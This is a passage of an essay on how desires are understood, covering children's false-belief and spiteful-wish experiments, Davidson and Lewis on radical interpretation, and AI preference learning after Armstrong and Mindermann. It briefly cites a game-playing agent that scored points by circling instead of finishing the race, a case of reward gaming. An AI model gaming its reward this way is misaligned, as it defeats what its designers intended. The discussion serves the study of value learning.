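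Children who passed the false-belief test poached about two and a half times as often as children who failed it. The link held when Priewasser and colleagues controlled for age, verbal intelligence, working memory and the ability to hold back a response. In *Will to win forms at four years old*, a University of Warwick press release about the study, Roessler adds that the children who failed the test didn't retaliate even when other players took their beads. He thinks this is especially significant because children who understood what the poacher was trying to do should occasionally have retaliated.

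The results fit Perner and Roessler's view, but it isn't clear that the game tests what they say it tests. It can be good for Anna that Anna wins and good for Ben that Ben wins. Like the statements about broccoli and crackers, both can be true at once, even though Anna and Ben can't both win. They seem to conflict only if we assume that Ben also has reason to promote what is good for Anna. So a child could understand the game by attributing to each player an agent-relative reason to win, without thinking about how winning looks to anyone. Perner and Roessler could reply that young children haven't yet grasped reasons of this kind. But then the children's difficulty would be with agent-relative reasons, and might have little to do with desires.

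The children may also have understood poaching but been unwilling to do it. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) found that young preschoolers were better at giving someone a false belief when cooperating with that person than when competing. Their memory and self-control didn't differ between cooperation and competition. So a competitive game may be a poor way to find out what young children know about other minds.

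Proft, Hoss and colleagues (2021), in *Do children understand desires before they understand beliefs?*, tried to separate what children understand from what they are willing to do. In their game, 81 three-year-olds played against Sticky, a puppet monster who loves to eat stickers. Each player needed two wooden blocks as stepping stones to cross a painted river, and the first across won a glittering sticker. An arrow on a wheel pointed to one of two trays, and the players received the blocks on that tray. In the competitive version of the game, the trays held:

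- one block for the child and none for Sticky, or
- one block for the child and one for Sticky.

As with the beads, the child gained the same amount either way, so her only reason to prefer the tray without a block for Sticky was wanting to get ahead. The experimenters asked each child which way she wanted the arrow to point and which way Sticky wanted it to point. The 27 children in this version who didn't reliably pass the false-belief test got both answers right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When these children chose a tray themselves in other rounds, they favoured themselves no more often than chance.

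Proft and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds can understand competing desires before they use this understanding to compete. The children may have wanted to be nice to Sticky, and they could give him a block in the first round and still win in the next. But 40 per cent is not far above 25, and a child could say what Sticky wanted just by finding the tray with a block for him on it, which a pure teleologist could do as easily as she could offer an adult broccoli.

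*Competition in Early Childhood* (Keleş, 2026), a review of 56 studies, reports the link between false beliefs and poaching, and also that three-year-olds represent competing desires without consistently acting on them. The review also describes an experiment in which four-year-olds reasoned better about other people's differing desires after briefly cooperating, but not after briefly competing. This is another reason to look for a test without winners and losers.

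### Tearing up the frog's painting

Psychologists have used spiteful wishes, which they call wicked desires, for this purpose. In studies by Nicola Yuill (1984) and Yuill and colleagues (1996), children heard about characters who wanted to do something nasty, such as push another child off a swing, and succeeded. Children under four tended to say the character would feel bad, even though she had got what she wanted. From about four, they said she would be happy. At around ten, they began to say she would also feel some remorse.

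These results fit Perner and Roessler's account. Pushing someone off a swing for no reason is bad, so a pure teleologist can't see why it should please anyone. But Schünemann and colleagues point out that answering a question about feelings takes an extra step. The child has to work out what the character wants and whether she got it, and then infer how she feels. Even with ordinary desires, children learn to do this later than to say what someone wants. They also have to think about the pusher's pleasure and the victim's pain together. So the researchers asked children directly what a character wanted.

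In the study, 61 German children between 31 and 58 months old watched a puppet show. A frog leaves the child and an experimenter with a box of things he has made. A boy called Tom and a monkey sit on either side of a screen, so they can't see each other. The experimenter takes a painting out of the box, and Tom tells the child in a friendly voice that Monkey should tear it. In other trials Tom has a harmless wish, for instance that Monkey should hang a necklace on a stand. Monkey always does something else, such as putting the painting on a shelf. The experimenter, who has had her back turned, then asks the child what Tom wanted Monkey to do with the painting and what Monkey actually did.

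Each child had two trials with spiteful wishes, two with harmless wishes and two with false beliefs. The researchers left out any trial in which a child got Monkey's action wrong. A child passed one of the three types of trial if she answered correctly in all her remaining trials of that type. The researchers divided the children at the median age, about 41 months.

| | Younger children who passed | Older children who passed |
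|---|---|---|
| Spiteful wishes | 21 of 31 | 21 of 29 |
| Harmless wishes | 14 of 30 | 18 of 29 |
| False beliefs | 6 of 31 | 22 of 30 |

If Perner and Roessler are right, a child who fails with false beliefs should also fail with spiteful wishes. But among the younger half of the children, 16 passed with spiteful wishes and failed with false beliefs, and only one did the reverse. On their view, younger children should also find harmless wishes easier than spiteful ones, since it can be good to hang up a necklace, but they did better with the spiteful ones. Schünemann and colleagues say this difference may have arisen by chance or because tearing up a painting is more striking.

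On Perner and Roessler's view, the same children should also tend to pass both tasks or fail both. Of the 28 children who passed the false-belief task, 22 also passed the spiteful-wish task, but so did 20 of the 32 who failed the false-belief task. Older children generally did better, and when the researchers allowed for age in a simple regression, they found almost no relation between the two scores. They also report a more elaborate statistical model, but its overall result is unreliable as printed, because a chi-squared value of 14.891 with three degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.002, not the 0.058 in the paper.

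A child had to answer both false-belief questions correctly to pass that task, but 14 children had only one usable trial with a spiteful wish and could pass that task with one correct answer. This may have exaggerated the difference in the younger half, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 21 children and 6.

### Did the children just repeat Tom's words?

Tom says that Monkey should tear the painting, and soon after, the experimenter asks what Tom wanted. A child might answer "tear it" from memory, without thinking about Tom's desires.

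There is some evidence that children aren't just repeating what they heard. In similar tasks about beliefs, an experimenter tells children what a character believes, shows them that the belief is false, and asks what she believed. Children could pass by repeating what they were just told, but they usually fail until they are about four. Schünemann and colleagues piloted a version of their own task about beliefs instead of wishes, and children's scores on it correlated strongly with their scores on the false-belief test. Repeating a sentence apparently isn't so easy for young children when events have turned out differently. In 2003 Perner, Manuel Sprung and colleagues also found that German-speaking children can report what someone wanted well before they can report what someone said. If the children were only repeating words, they should have found the second at least as easy.

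A child might still have remembered Tom's words as an instruction. Small children hear a lot of instructions, and they know that "put your shoes on" is what their father told them to do even if they didn't do it. The researchers had Tom say what Monkey "should" do so that the children would have to infer what he wanted. But this wording also made it natural to think of his wish as an order, and a child can remember an order without thinking that obeying it would please the person who gave it.

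Perner and Roessler could also ask whether the children thought that tearing the painting was bad. Plenty of three-year-olds enjoy tearing paper, so some may have thought it would be fun for Monkey. It is harder to see how it would benefit Tom, who was behind a screen and couldn't watch. The test questions were about what Tom wanted and what Monkey did, so the answers don't show what the children thought of Tom's wish.

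Even if they did understand that Tom wanted the painting torn, they may not have understood why this appealed to him. The answer "he wanted Monkey to tear it" ascribes a pro attitude to Tom, as Davidson's schema requires, but it doesn't say what Tom thought was good about tearing the painting. Yuill's question about feelings seems to come closer to this. To say that a girl who pushed someone off a swing will be happy, a child has to see the fall as a success for the girl who pushed. So three-year-olds may know what a spiteful person wants but need another year to see why it appeals to that person. Schünemann and colleagues prefer to attribute the two methods' different results to the extra steps in Yuill's task, though they admit that their own results can't show the cause. It might help to ask three-year-olds why Tom wanted the painting torn.

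### Before and after four

Psychologists disagree about whether children begin to understand perspectives at four. In *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*, Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022) propose that infants and toddlers have a practical understanding of false beliefs, which they show by responding appropriately to a person acting on a mistake, and develop a theoretical understanding later. If this is right, a child may be able to help Max find his chocolate before she can say where he will look for it. She might likewise react to someone's spite before she can describe it, although the paper is about beliefs.

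Other evidence suggests that some of the abilities we need to explain actions develop after four. To explain what Max does, we have to combine what he wants with what he believes. *Children's understanding of the subjectivity of intentions* (Blomberg, Lonquich and colleagues, 2025) examined how well children can do this. In one story, a little pirate wants a coin that he thinks is on one island, but another pirate has secretly moved it to a different island. A storm comes up, and the little pirate arrives at one of the islands. The experimenter asks whether he went there himself or the wind drove him there. If he arrives at the island where the coin now is, the right answer is the wind, because he meant to go to the other one.

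A pure teleologist would get this wrong, since the pirate has landed where it is good for him to be. Blomberg and colleagues tested 246 children between four and seven and found that they reliably got such stories right only from about five or six. Earlier research had found that many children pass false-belief tests at four or five but still have trouble telling what a mistaken person intends to do. This is awkward for Perner and Roessler, because a child who can use teleology-in-perspective to predict where Max will go should be able to work out where the pirate meant to go. They could reply that reasoning backwards from where someone ended up is harder than predicting where he will go.

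### From children's explanations to reasons

If Perner and Roessler are right, young children treat reasons as facts about what is good, which don't depend on anyone's point of view. That wouldn't settle whether such reasons exist. A philosopher who believes in desire-independent reasons might conclude that we recognise them before we learn any theory, and a subjectivist might conclude that belief in them is a childish simplification that some philosophers never outgrow. Neither conclusion follows, because how children think about reasons doesn't show whether they are right, just as their belief that the sun moves across the sky doesn't show whether it does.

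The opposite result wouldn't settle which reasons exist either. If three-year-olds recognise that Tom wants the painting torn, it doesn't follow that his wish gives anyone even a slight reason to tear it. A child can say what Tom wanted and still be glad that Monkey put the painting on the shelf.

The experiments can test claims about how people understand each other, such as the claim that we can't ascribe a desire to a person without seeing some good in what the person wants. Evidence that three-year-olds do this would count against the claim. Anscombe's claim is harder to test in this way, because she could accept that a child can report what Tom wants but deny that the child finds it intelligible. Tom's wish is also a poor example to use against her, because most adults understand spite well enough and could suggest that Tom is jealous of the frog.

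A better test would give Tom a brute desire. He might say that Monkey should rub the painting along the north-east side of the box, but give no reason. If the asymmetry account is right, three-year-olds should report this wish about as easily as the wish about the necklace. If Perner and Roessler are right, children under four should find it as hard as a false belief, and older children should manage only if they can imagine how rubbing the painting there might seem worth doing to Tom. It would also be interesting to see how many children asked him why.

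## Interpreting a stranger: how much must we share to read another's desires?

Tom told the children what he wanted, and they understood his German. An observer who meets a stranger may have neither advantage. She has to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean all at once, from his actions and the sounds he makes. Philosophers call this radical interpretation. Donald Davidson thought it could succeed only if the stranger's beliefs and values were largely like our own. If he was right, there is a limit to how much a person's desires can differ from ours.

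In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagines an observer who knows every physical fact about a stranger, Karl, and asks how these facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. Even a simple action can fit very different accounts of his beliefs and desires.

### Water or poison

Suppose Karl picks up a bottle and drinks from it. Perhaps he wants water and thinks the bottle contains water. Or perhaps he wants poison and thinks it contains poison. Decision theory, which both Davidson and Lewis used to describe how beliefs and desires lead to action, makes the problem precise. It scores an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by how likely the agent thinks it is, and adding up the results:

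Score of drinking = P(water) × V(drinking water) + P(poison) × V(drinking poison)

Suppose leaving the bottle alone scores 0. If Karl is thirsty, he might be 90 per cent sure that the bottle contains water rather than poison, and value drinking water at 10 and drinking poison at −50. Drinking then scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If he wants to die, he might be 90 per cent sure that it contains poison, and value drinking poison at 10 and drinking water at −50. Drinking scores 4 again, so he drinks in either case.

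Watching the stranger for longer doesn't help much. Suppose he puts down another bottle because its label says "poison". That seems to show that he was thirsty, but we can still hold that he wanted poison if we suppose he thinks people write "poison" on water to stop thieves from drinking it. If he stays healthy and comes back for more, he must think the poison is slow. If he says "I want water", "water" may be his word for poison. As long as we swap water and poison throughout his beliefs, desires and vocabulary, both explanations fit his behavior equally well.

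The second explanation gets sillier each time, but nothing Karl does contradicts it. To reject it, the observer has to assume something about what people are likely to believe or want.

### Charity and humanity

Davidson's assumption is the principle of charity. In a line that Lewis quotes, Davidson says that we should try to find the stranger free of contradictions, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". We judge what is true or good by our own standards. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, gives the example of a stranger who accepts a certain sentence when the moon is full and at no other time. We assume that he is right about the moon and conclude that the sentence means that the moon is full.

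Under the principle of charity, we shouldn't attribute false beliefs or bad aims to people if we can make equally good sense of them otherwise, but we can still conclude that they are sometimes mistaken. If a man has used "rabbit" as we do for weeks and then applies it to a hedgehog whose head he can't see, it is easier to suppose that he has misidentified the animal than to change our translation.

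In 1973 Richard Grandy objected that the principle of charity can lead us to interpret people as right when they are plainly wrong. Suppose Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. He is looking at a man who is drinking water from a martini glass and who isn't a philosopher. The only guest with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Under the principle of charity, we should take Paul to mean the man in the garden, because that makes his remark true. But Paul obviously has a false belief about the man in front of him.

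Grandy's alternative, the principle of humanity, is to interpret a person so that the connections between their beliefs, desires and surroundings are as much like our own as possible. Under this principle, we can't attribute to Paul a belief he had no way of acquiring, even a true one, but we can attribute to him any mistake that we would have made in his place.

Lewis lists six constraints, some of which may follow from the others:

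- Charity forbids us to give Karl beliefs and desires that, in our opinion, his life has given him no reason to have.
- Rationalization forbids beliefs and desires that would have made some other action better than the one he chose.
- Truthfulness forbids translations on which Karl and the people he talks to don't generally try to speak the truth and expect it of each other.
- Generativity forbids translations that no finite set of rules could produce.
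- Manifestation forbids beliefs that Karl wouldn't normally be willing to express, unless he has a reason to hide them.
- The triangle principle forbids us to say that he has a belief or desire when we put it in our words but lacks it when he puts it in his.

Lewis's version of charity is closer to Grandy's principle than to Davidson's. He suggests that we look for a set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his. If Karl pours milk on the ground every spring because he thinks it keeps his children healthy, we can explain this by a desire we share, for our children to be healthy, without giving him a basic desire to spill milk. Lewis asks only for an approximate match because upbringing can change basic values as well as beliefs, so Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

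### Born on a Monday

According to *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023), Lewis later divided the constraints into two groups. Principles of fit require the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl to match what he does and what he would do if he received further evidence. Both explanations of the bottle can meet this requirement. Lewis therefore added principles of humanity, which we use mainly to choose between explanations that fit equally well. They limit which basic desires we can attribute to people, what we can suppose they find plausible before they have any evidence, and how contrived the contents of their beliefs and desires can be.

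Lewis's example of a contrived desire is to have

a long life, unless one was born on a Monday, in which case life for an even number of weeks.

Suppose Karl was born on a Tuesday and knows it. He takes his medicine and looks both ways before he crosses the road. An ordinary desire for a long life explains this, but so does Lewis's odd desire, because the part about Mondays doesn't apply to him. We could ask what Karl would do if he found a birth certificate that said Monday. If he would carry on as before, that seems to count against the odd desire. But we could still say he has the odd desire if we also gave him an odd belief, such as that his medicine always makes a person live an even number of weeks. Lewis's constraint forbids this. If an ordinary desire explains what Karl does just as well, we should say he has the ordinary one.

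This doesn't rule out someone having the strange desire. If Karl found the certificate, started counting weeks and asked his doctor to help him avoid dying in an odd-numbered one, a desire for a long life would no longer explain his behavior. Lewis says his presumptions are defeasible, meaning that enough evidence can overturn them. Parfit's man also has a desire that involves a day of the week, but his affects his choices, since he books painful operations for Tuesdays.

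Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), sounds stricter about the saucer of mud. He agrees with Anscombe that a basic craving for one "would be unintelligible". But he gives this as an example of a presumptive limit, so he probably doesn't mean that we could never ascribe such a craving. If Karl keeps fetching mud, the observer should first look for something he wants it for. If she has tried every other explanation and none fits, the presumption against a basic craving is much weaker.

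### One brute desire and a mind full of them

Lewis thinks our everyday understanding of people requires them to be only roughly rational, so they can still forget things, reason badly and hold conflicting opinions. Davidson also allowed for irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he thought of the mind as loosely divided, so that a desire in one part could cause something in another without being a reason for it.

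The man who turns on every radio could therefore have one brute desire in an otherwise ordinary mind. His ordinary desires and beliefs help us identify the odd one. When he turns on a radio, he might want it to be on, or he might be cold and think that radios are heaters. We can rule out the second explanation because he puts on a coat when he is cold and holds his hands near the stove. If we couldn't assume that he wants to be warm and knows what stoves do, we would have much less idea why he turned on the radio.

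There may still be no definite answer to whether the radio man wants to turn the radio on. Lewis mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible case in which no interpretation satisfies all the constraints and several compromises do equally well. The radio man may be another. If we attribute the desire to him, we can't see the point of it, but without it we can't make sense of his trips to the electrical shops. That would explain why philosophers have struggled to agree about him.

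Imagine a woman whose only basic desires are brute ones, to count blades of grass and to lean twigs against her house. She still has to eat, sleep and stay out of the road to keep counting. So most of what she does looks ordinary, and we can learn from it what she believes about food and traffic. We might at first suppose she enjoys her meals, but we would start to doubt this if she stopped eating as soon as no grass was left to count. She has none of our basic desires, yet an observer could probably work out what she wants.

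Someone who had brute desires about everything, including the means to his other ends, would be much harder to interpret. He might want food but also want to drop every spoon he picks up, walk away from any table he sits down at, and call things by the wrong names, but only on some days. Each of his actions would fit a huge number of beliefs and desires, and nothing else he did would help us choose between them. Lewis says that states which "habitually offend" against our common understanding of people eventually stop counting as beliefs and desires, though he thinks there is no exact point at which this happens.

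Charity is therefore compatible with any single desire being alien to us. Similarly, an English speaker can mispronounce any given word, but someone who mispronounced nearly all of them in no regular way wouldn't be speaking English.

Even this limit may not apply to each individual. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admits that he stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way". If Karl is a damaged member of a normal species, what a state does in other members may determine what it counts as in him. Karl could then want water even though his state makes him drop spoons, because the same state makes other people look for water. An observer would have to watch those other people as well as Karl to find this out.

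### Shared values or coherence?

The example of the woman who counts grass suggests that an observer needs a stranger to be coherent more than the observer needs to share the stranger's values. Davidson required more agreement than this. In "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), which Ludwig quotes, he says that we have to match other people's values with ours, though only enough "to give point to our differences". He argues that we find out what people's attitudes are about by identifying things that affect them and us in similar ways.

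Ludwig thinks this argument works better for beliefs than for desires. Beliefs are supposed to match the world, so we can look at the moon to find out what someone probably believes about it. But people often want things that don't exist yet, so we can't discover what they want in the same way. We have to look for desires that would make their behaviour reasonable, given what they believe.

This procedure can explain why Karl drinks from the bottle without assuming that he values what we value. If the bottle contains water and he has had a good look at it, we can infer, by charity about beliefs, that he thinks it is water. Since he drinks it, he presumably wants water. Charity about beliefs helps less with the desire about Mondays, because Karl can be right about his birthday and his medicine and will take the medicine on either account of what he wants. To choose between the two accounts,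 we still need a presumption about desires, but it can be as weak as a preference for less contrived ones.

Robert Myers defends Davidson in his half of *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, which is about values. Claudine Verheggen wrote the other half, on how thoughts get their content. According to Ludwig, Myers applies charity first to people's beliefs about what they have reason to do. He then argues that their desires, taken as a whole, respond to these beliefs. If so, people who share many beliefs about reasons will also tend to want similar things.

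Myers describes a chess player who wants to beat good opponents because he thinks the skill this takes is worth developing. He would win more often if he unnerved them, but he isn't at all disposed to try. Myers thinks we can't explain this if a desire to win is just a disposition to do whatever makes winning more likely. Ludwig replies that nobody needs to hold such a crude theory. If the player cares more about improving than about anything he could get by unnerving people, fair play scores higher in the formula we used for the bottle. His desires and ordinary beliefs explain what he does, without any separate belief about reasons.

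This seems right about what the player does, but it may not explain why he feels no temptation, since an option with a lower score might still attract him. Ludwig avoids the problem by equating being disposed to act with intending to act, but Myers could reasonably mean something weaker.

Ludwig also argues that we could understand people whose beliefs about reasons were very different from ours. Suppose a community thinks it is wrong to step on anyone's shadow. Its members take long detours at sunset, scold their children for stepping on shadows and feel ashamed when they do it themselves. We could translate the word they use for such acts as "wrong" because of how it guides their behaviour, even though we see nothing wrong with stepping on shadows.

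Ludwig's other example is a group of sociopaths who settle on an island and raise children like themselves. After several generations, the islanders have lost most of our moral vocabulary. He thinks visitors could interpret them without much difficulty, although the only beliefs about reasons they shared with us would be about prudence and evidence.

The example is convincing about morality. But the islanders presumably still want food, shelter and comfort, and visitors would rely on these desires to understand them. Davidson could say he meant these shared values. He would then have shown only that strangers must want some of the things we want, which is much less than most people expect from an argument about objective values.

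### From being understood to having a reason

Someone who wanted to use charity to establish universal reasons might argue as follows:

1. A person has desires only if an interpreter could make sense of them.
2. She could do so only if most of them were for things that she considers good.
3. So everyone who has desires mostly wants things that we consider good.
4. So there are things that everyone has reason to pursue.

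The woman who counts grass casts doubt on the second step, unless we include her desire for lunch, which she has only because of the grass. Even if we accept that step, the word "mostly" allows for Parfit's man, who wants to avoid pain on six days out of seven.

The last step has a different problem. A subjectivist can agree that everyone has a reason to pursue what everyone wants, but will say that the reason comes from wanting it. Davidson hoped to avoid this because he thought that what we share with others in order to interpret them also helps settle which values are correct. But a stranger and an interpreter might share a mistake, so he also needs to claim that such widespread agreement about value can't be wrong.

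Beesley (2011), in *Making sense of reasons*, develops a theory of reasons from Davidson's work without making that claim. He takes the constraints on interpretation to be purely formal, coming from decision theory and the theory of meaning. On his proposal, to have a reason to do something is to have beliefs and desires that make it rational to do it. He accepts that this gives nobody a reason that is independent of what they want, and suggests basing moral reasons on the desires that go with empathy. This seems the safer conclusion to draw from interpretation, but formal constraints alone don't rule out the Karl who is looking for poison.

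### Limits of the observer

An observer who can't make sense of someone may only have learned something about herself. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* raises this worry about Lewis in its chapter *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, where the question is whether we can ever understand other people on their own terms or always fit them into our preconceptions. Aristotle's remarks about people who eat dirt show how easily this can happen. If charity is just advice to assume that others are like us, we can't use it to determine what desires they are able to have.

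Lewis answers that he was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how an observer could find out what Karl wants. The observer only dramatises the question. In his view, the constraints belong to a common understanding of people that also defines the words "belief" and "desire". If nothing in Karl comes close to satisfying them, he has no desires, rather than desires we are too narrow-minded to see. Real observers can still be wrong about him because they know too little or have odd ideas about what people enjoy.

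This doesn't completely remove the worry, because under Lewis's principle of charity, we judge what Karl ought to want by our own opinions. Lewis asks whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold, and obviously we can't. But observers with very different values might interpret Karl differently, and each group could say that its own constraints define "desire".

Elliott explains Lewis's view of content by comparing it with temperature. We use numbers to represent how hot things are, but first we have to choose a unit and a zero point. Similarly, we describe a person's inner states by what they are beliefs about or desires for, and these descriptions have to match the states' causes and effects. When several sets of descriptions match equally well, we use the principles of humanity to choose among them. These principles play the same role as the choice of a zero point for temperature.

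The comparison makes the principles look harmless, but it doesn't fit Karl and his bottle very well. Soup is equally hot whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit, whereas it seems to matter a lot whether Karl wanted a drink or wanted to die. Lewis could reply that, given what we mean by "want", Karl wanted a drink. Lewis also refuses to believe that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. He says that if someone proved to him that the constraints we have found allow this, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found them all.

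## A machine that watches one person: what behaviour can reveal about values

David Lewis asked how the physical facts about Karl settle what Karl wants. Researchers in artificial intelligence have a more practical problem. It is very hard to write down in advance everything people care about, so they would like a machine to work out what people value by watching what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It learned to score highly by crashing round in circles, so it never finished the course.

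That program learned by reinforcement learning. The programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the program learns to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner instead starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If a woman walks past two cafés every morning to reach a third, the learner might conclude that the third café is worth the extra walk to her.

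This inference assumes that she is good at getting what she wants. Early methods assumed that people always choose the best action open to them. Later ones usually allow for slips by assuming that people choose better actions more often:

The chance of an action is proportional to exp(value of the action).

If one action is worth 2 to her and the only alternative is worth 0, the formula implies that she will choose the better one about 88 per cent of the time. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose that every week for a year she puts off going to the dentist, although she would gladly trade an hour in the chair for a year without toothache. Under the formula, fifty postponements are far too many to be slips, so the learner will conclude that she prefers the toothache.

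### Wanting and being good at getting

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner can find out without assuming that people are good at getting what they want. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, foresight, biases and bad habits. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

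p(R) = π

The learner sees only the policy and has to work out the other two. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching the person further would reveal nothing new.

Even so, any reward function fits the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy.

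Quinn's man, who turns on radios for no further purpose, shows how different the explanations can be. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives at least three for everything he does:

- He is fully rational. His reward function gives 1 to whatever he in fact does and 0 to everything else, and his planner always picks the action with the highest reward. So he wants to turn on each radio, and he does.
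- He is fully anti-rational. His reward function gives −1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, and his planner always picks the action with the lowest reward. He hates turning on radios and unfailingly does what he hates.
- He is indifferent. His reward function gives 0 to everything, and his planner would produce the same behaviour whatever the rewards were. He wants nothing and just goes around turning on radios.

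All three predict the same behaviour. When Karl drank from the bottle, we could swap water and poison in his desires only if we also swapped them in his beliefs. Here we can leave the man's beliefs alone, because we are changing how well he acts on his desires.

A machine that guesses wrong can do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result about learners that receive corrupted rewards. Whatever the machine does for the man, under some reward function, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could make. Since every reward function fits the man's behaviour, the machine can't rule that one out.

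### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. It would be natural to hope that this rules out the man who unfailingly does what he hates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out in full, and they reason like this:

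1. Given any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, a very short program can work out the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a very short program can write out each of the three explanations above.
3. So those three are about as simple as any explanation can be.

A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. Suppose a woman wants to be healthy and is fairly good at looking after herself. The program only has to add two minus signs to turn this into an account of someone who wants to be ill and is fairly bad at it.

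The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is only one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages in which steps such as "apply the planner" are short. This restriction seems fair, because anyone designing a language to favour the sensible explanation would already have to know which explanation was sensible.

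They also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the three extreme ones, mainly because it would have to describe exactly how people go wrong. In an experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for things, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people value would have to separate the effect of the digits from their liking for chocolate, and do the same for hundreds of other biases. The indifferent explanation needs none of this, because it copies what people do.

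Lewis also preferred less contrived desires, but only among explanations that made sense of what Karl does. This requirement rules out a Karl who unfailingly does what he hates. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, it did much more to narrow the explanations than the preference for simplicity did.

### Three muted radios

In practice a learner considers only a few of the possible explanations, and starts with some idea of how likely each one is. Suppose a machine watches a man turn on three radios, one after another, all with the volume at zero. The machine considers three explanations: he wants to hear music, he wants the radios to be on, or he does it out of habit. The figures in this example are invented.

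Most people who turn on radios want to hear something, so the machine starts with a probability of 0.90 that the man wants music, 0.08 that he is acting from habit, and 0.02 that he wants radios to be on. Someone who wanted music would rarely turn on a muted radio, though he might fail to notice the volume, so the machine sets the probability of each such act at 0.05 if he wants music and 0.9 under either of the other explanations.

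To update its probabilities, the machine multiplies each starting probability by the chance of what it saw:

- Music: 0.90 × 0.05³ = 0.0001125
- Desire: 0.02 × 0.9³ = 0.01458
- Habit: 0.08 × 0.9³ = 0.05832

It then divides each result by the total, about 0.073.

| Explanation | At the start | After one radio | After three radios |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants music | 90% | 33% | 0.2% |
| He wants the radios to be on | 2% | 13% | 20% |
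| Mere habit | 8% | 53% | 80% |

The machine was almost sure at the start that he turned radios on for the music, and watching him turn on three muted radios was enough to overturn that. But habit is still four times as likely as a desire to have the radios on, just as it was at the start, because both explanations predict that he will turn on muted radios. Watching him turn on another fifty wouldn't change that ratio. If we swap the two starting probabilities, the machine ends up 80 per cent sure that he wants the radios on and 20 per cent sure that it is a habit.

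The machine might have got its starting probabilities by watching other people. But to learn how often people act out of habit, it would have had to tell their habits from their desires, which is the problem it now has with this man.

The machine could look for a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) considers robots whose lessons leave it unclear whether some feature of a task matters to the person teaching them. It proposes that the robot draw the person's attention to that feature when asking which of two options they prefer. Our machine could offer to turn on a radio in the next room, so that the radio would be on without the man touching a switch. If he wants radios to be on, he might accept 90 per cent of the time. If he just reaches for switches out of habit, he shouldn't care either way and might accept half the time.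 After he accepts five such offers, the probability that he wants radios to be on rises from 20 to about 83 per cent.

This is real progress, but the machine can learn from the man's answers only if it assumes that habits are fairly simple and don't adapt to new ways of getting the same result. Without that assumption, the man might have a more elaborate habit that includes saying yes when anyone offers to turn on a radio. If the machine has to consider every such possibility, it again can't rule out the indifferent planner, which can copy any behaviour.

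Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside the agent may also help. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very good hand, but Bob is playing as though his is even better. She decides to call, which means matching his bet and seeing who wins. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, from his confidence, that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner.

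We would still need to know that the part of the code labelled "cards" keeps track of the cards. A human brain has no labels, so we would have to find out what its states stand for and decide which of them count as wanting something. A scan might show that the man with the radios makes detailed plans to turn them on but feels nothing about them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a man wants to turn them on.

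### What the learner has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions it can't get from observation alone, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Since their result applies to human observers too, they infer that we must share many such assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity would be one example.

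Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give other assumptions. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Others are that moral values matter more than tastes, and that people would want to be rid of their unconscious prejudices. They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand, partly because many of the assumptions seem too obvious to mention.

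The word "normative" is used here for two kinds of assumption. One kind, such as the assumption that red-faced people who shout are angry, is about psychology and helps explain what people do. The other kind, such as the assumption that moral values matter more than tastes, is about which considerations should count for more. A machine could use the first kind to explain people very well and still be unable to work out what to do when a person's values conflict.

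If the learner makes strong assumptions about what people want, it will sometimes treat an unusual taste as a mistake. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, asked 83 people to predict the choices of four computer-controlled players. In each round, a player chose between two options, A and B, which gave different numbers of points to itself and to someone else. It scored A like this, and chose A if the score was above zero:

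Score of A = s × (own points from A − own points from B) + t × (other's points from A − other's points from B)

Here s is the weight the player gives its own points and t is the weight it gives the other's. The selfish player had s = 1 and t = 0. A player the researchers called masochistic had s = −1 and t = 0, so it always chose fewer points for itself.

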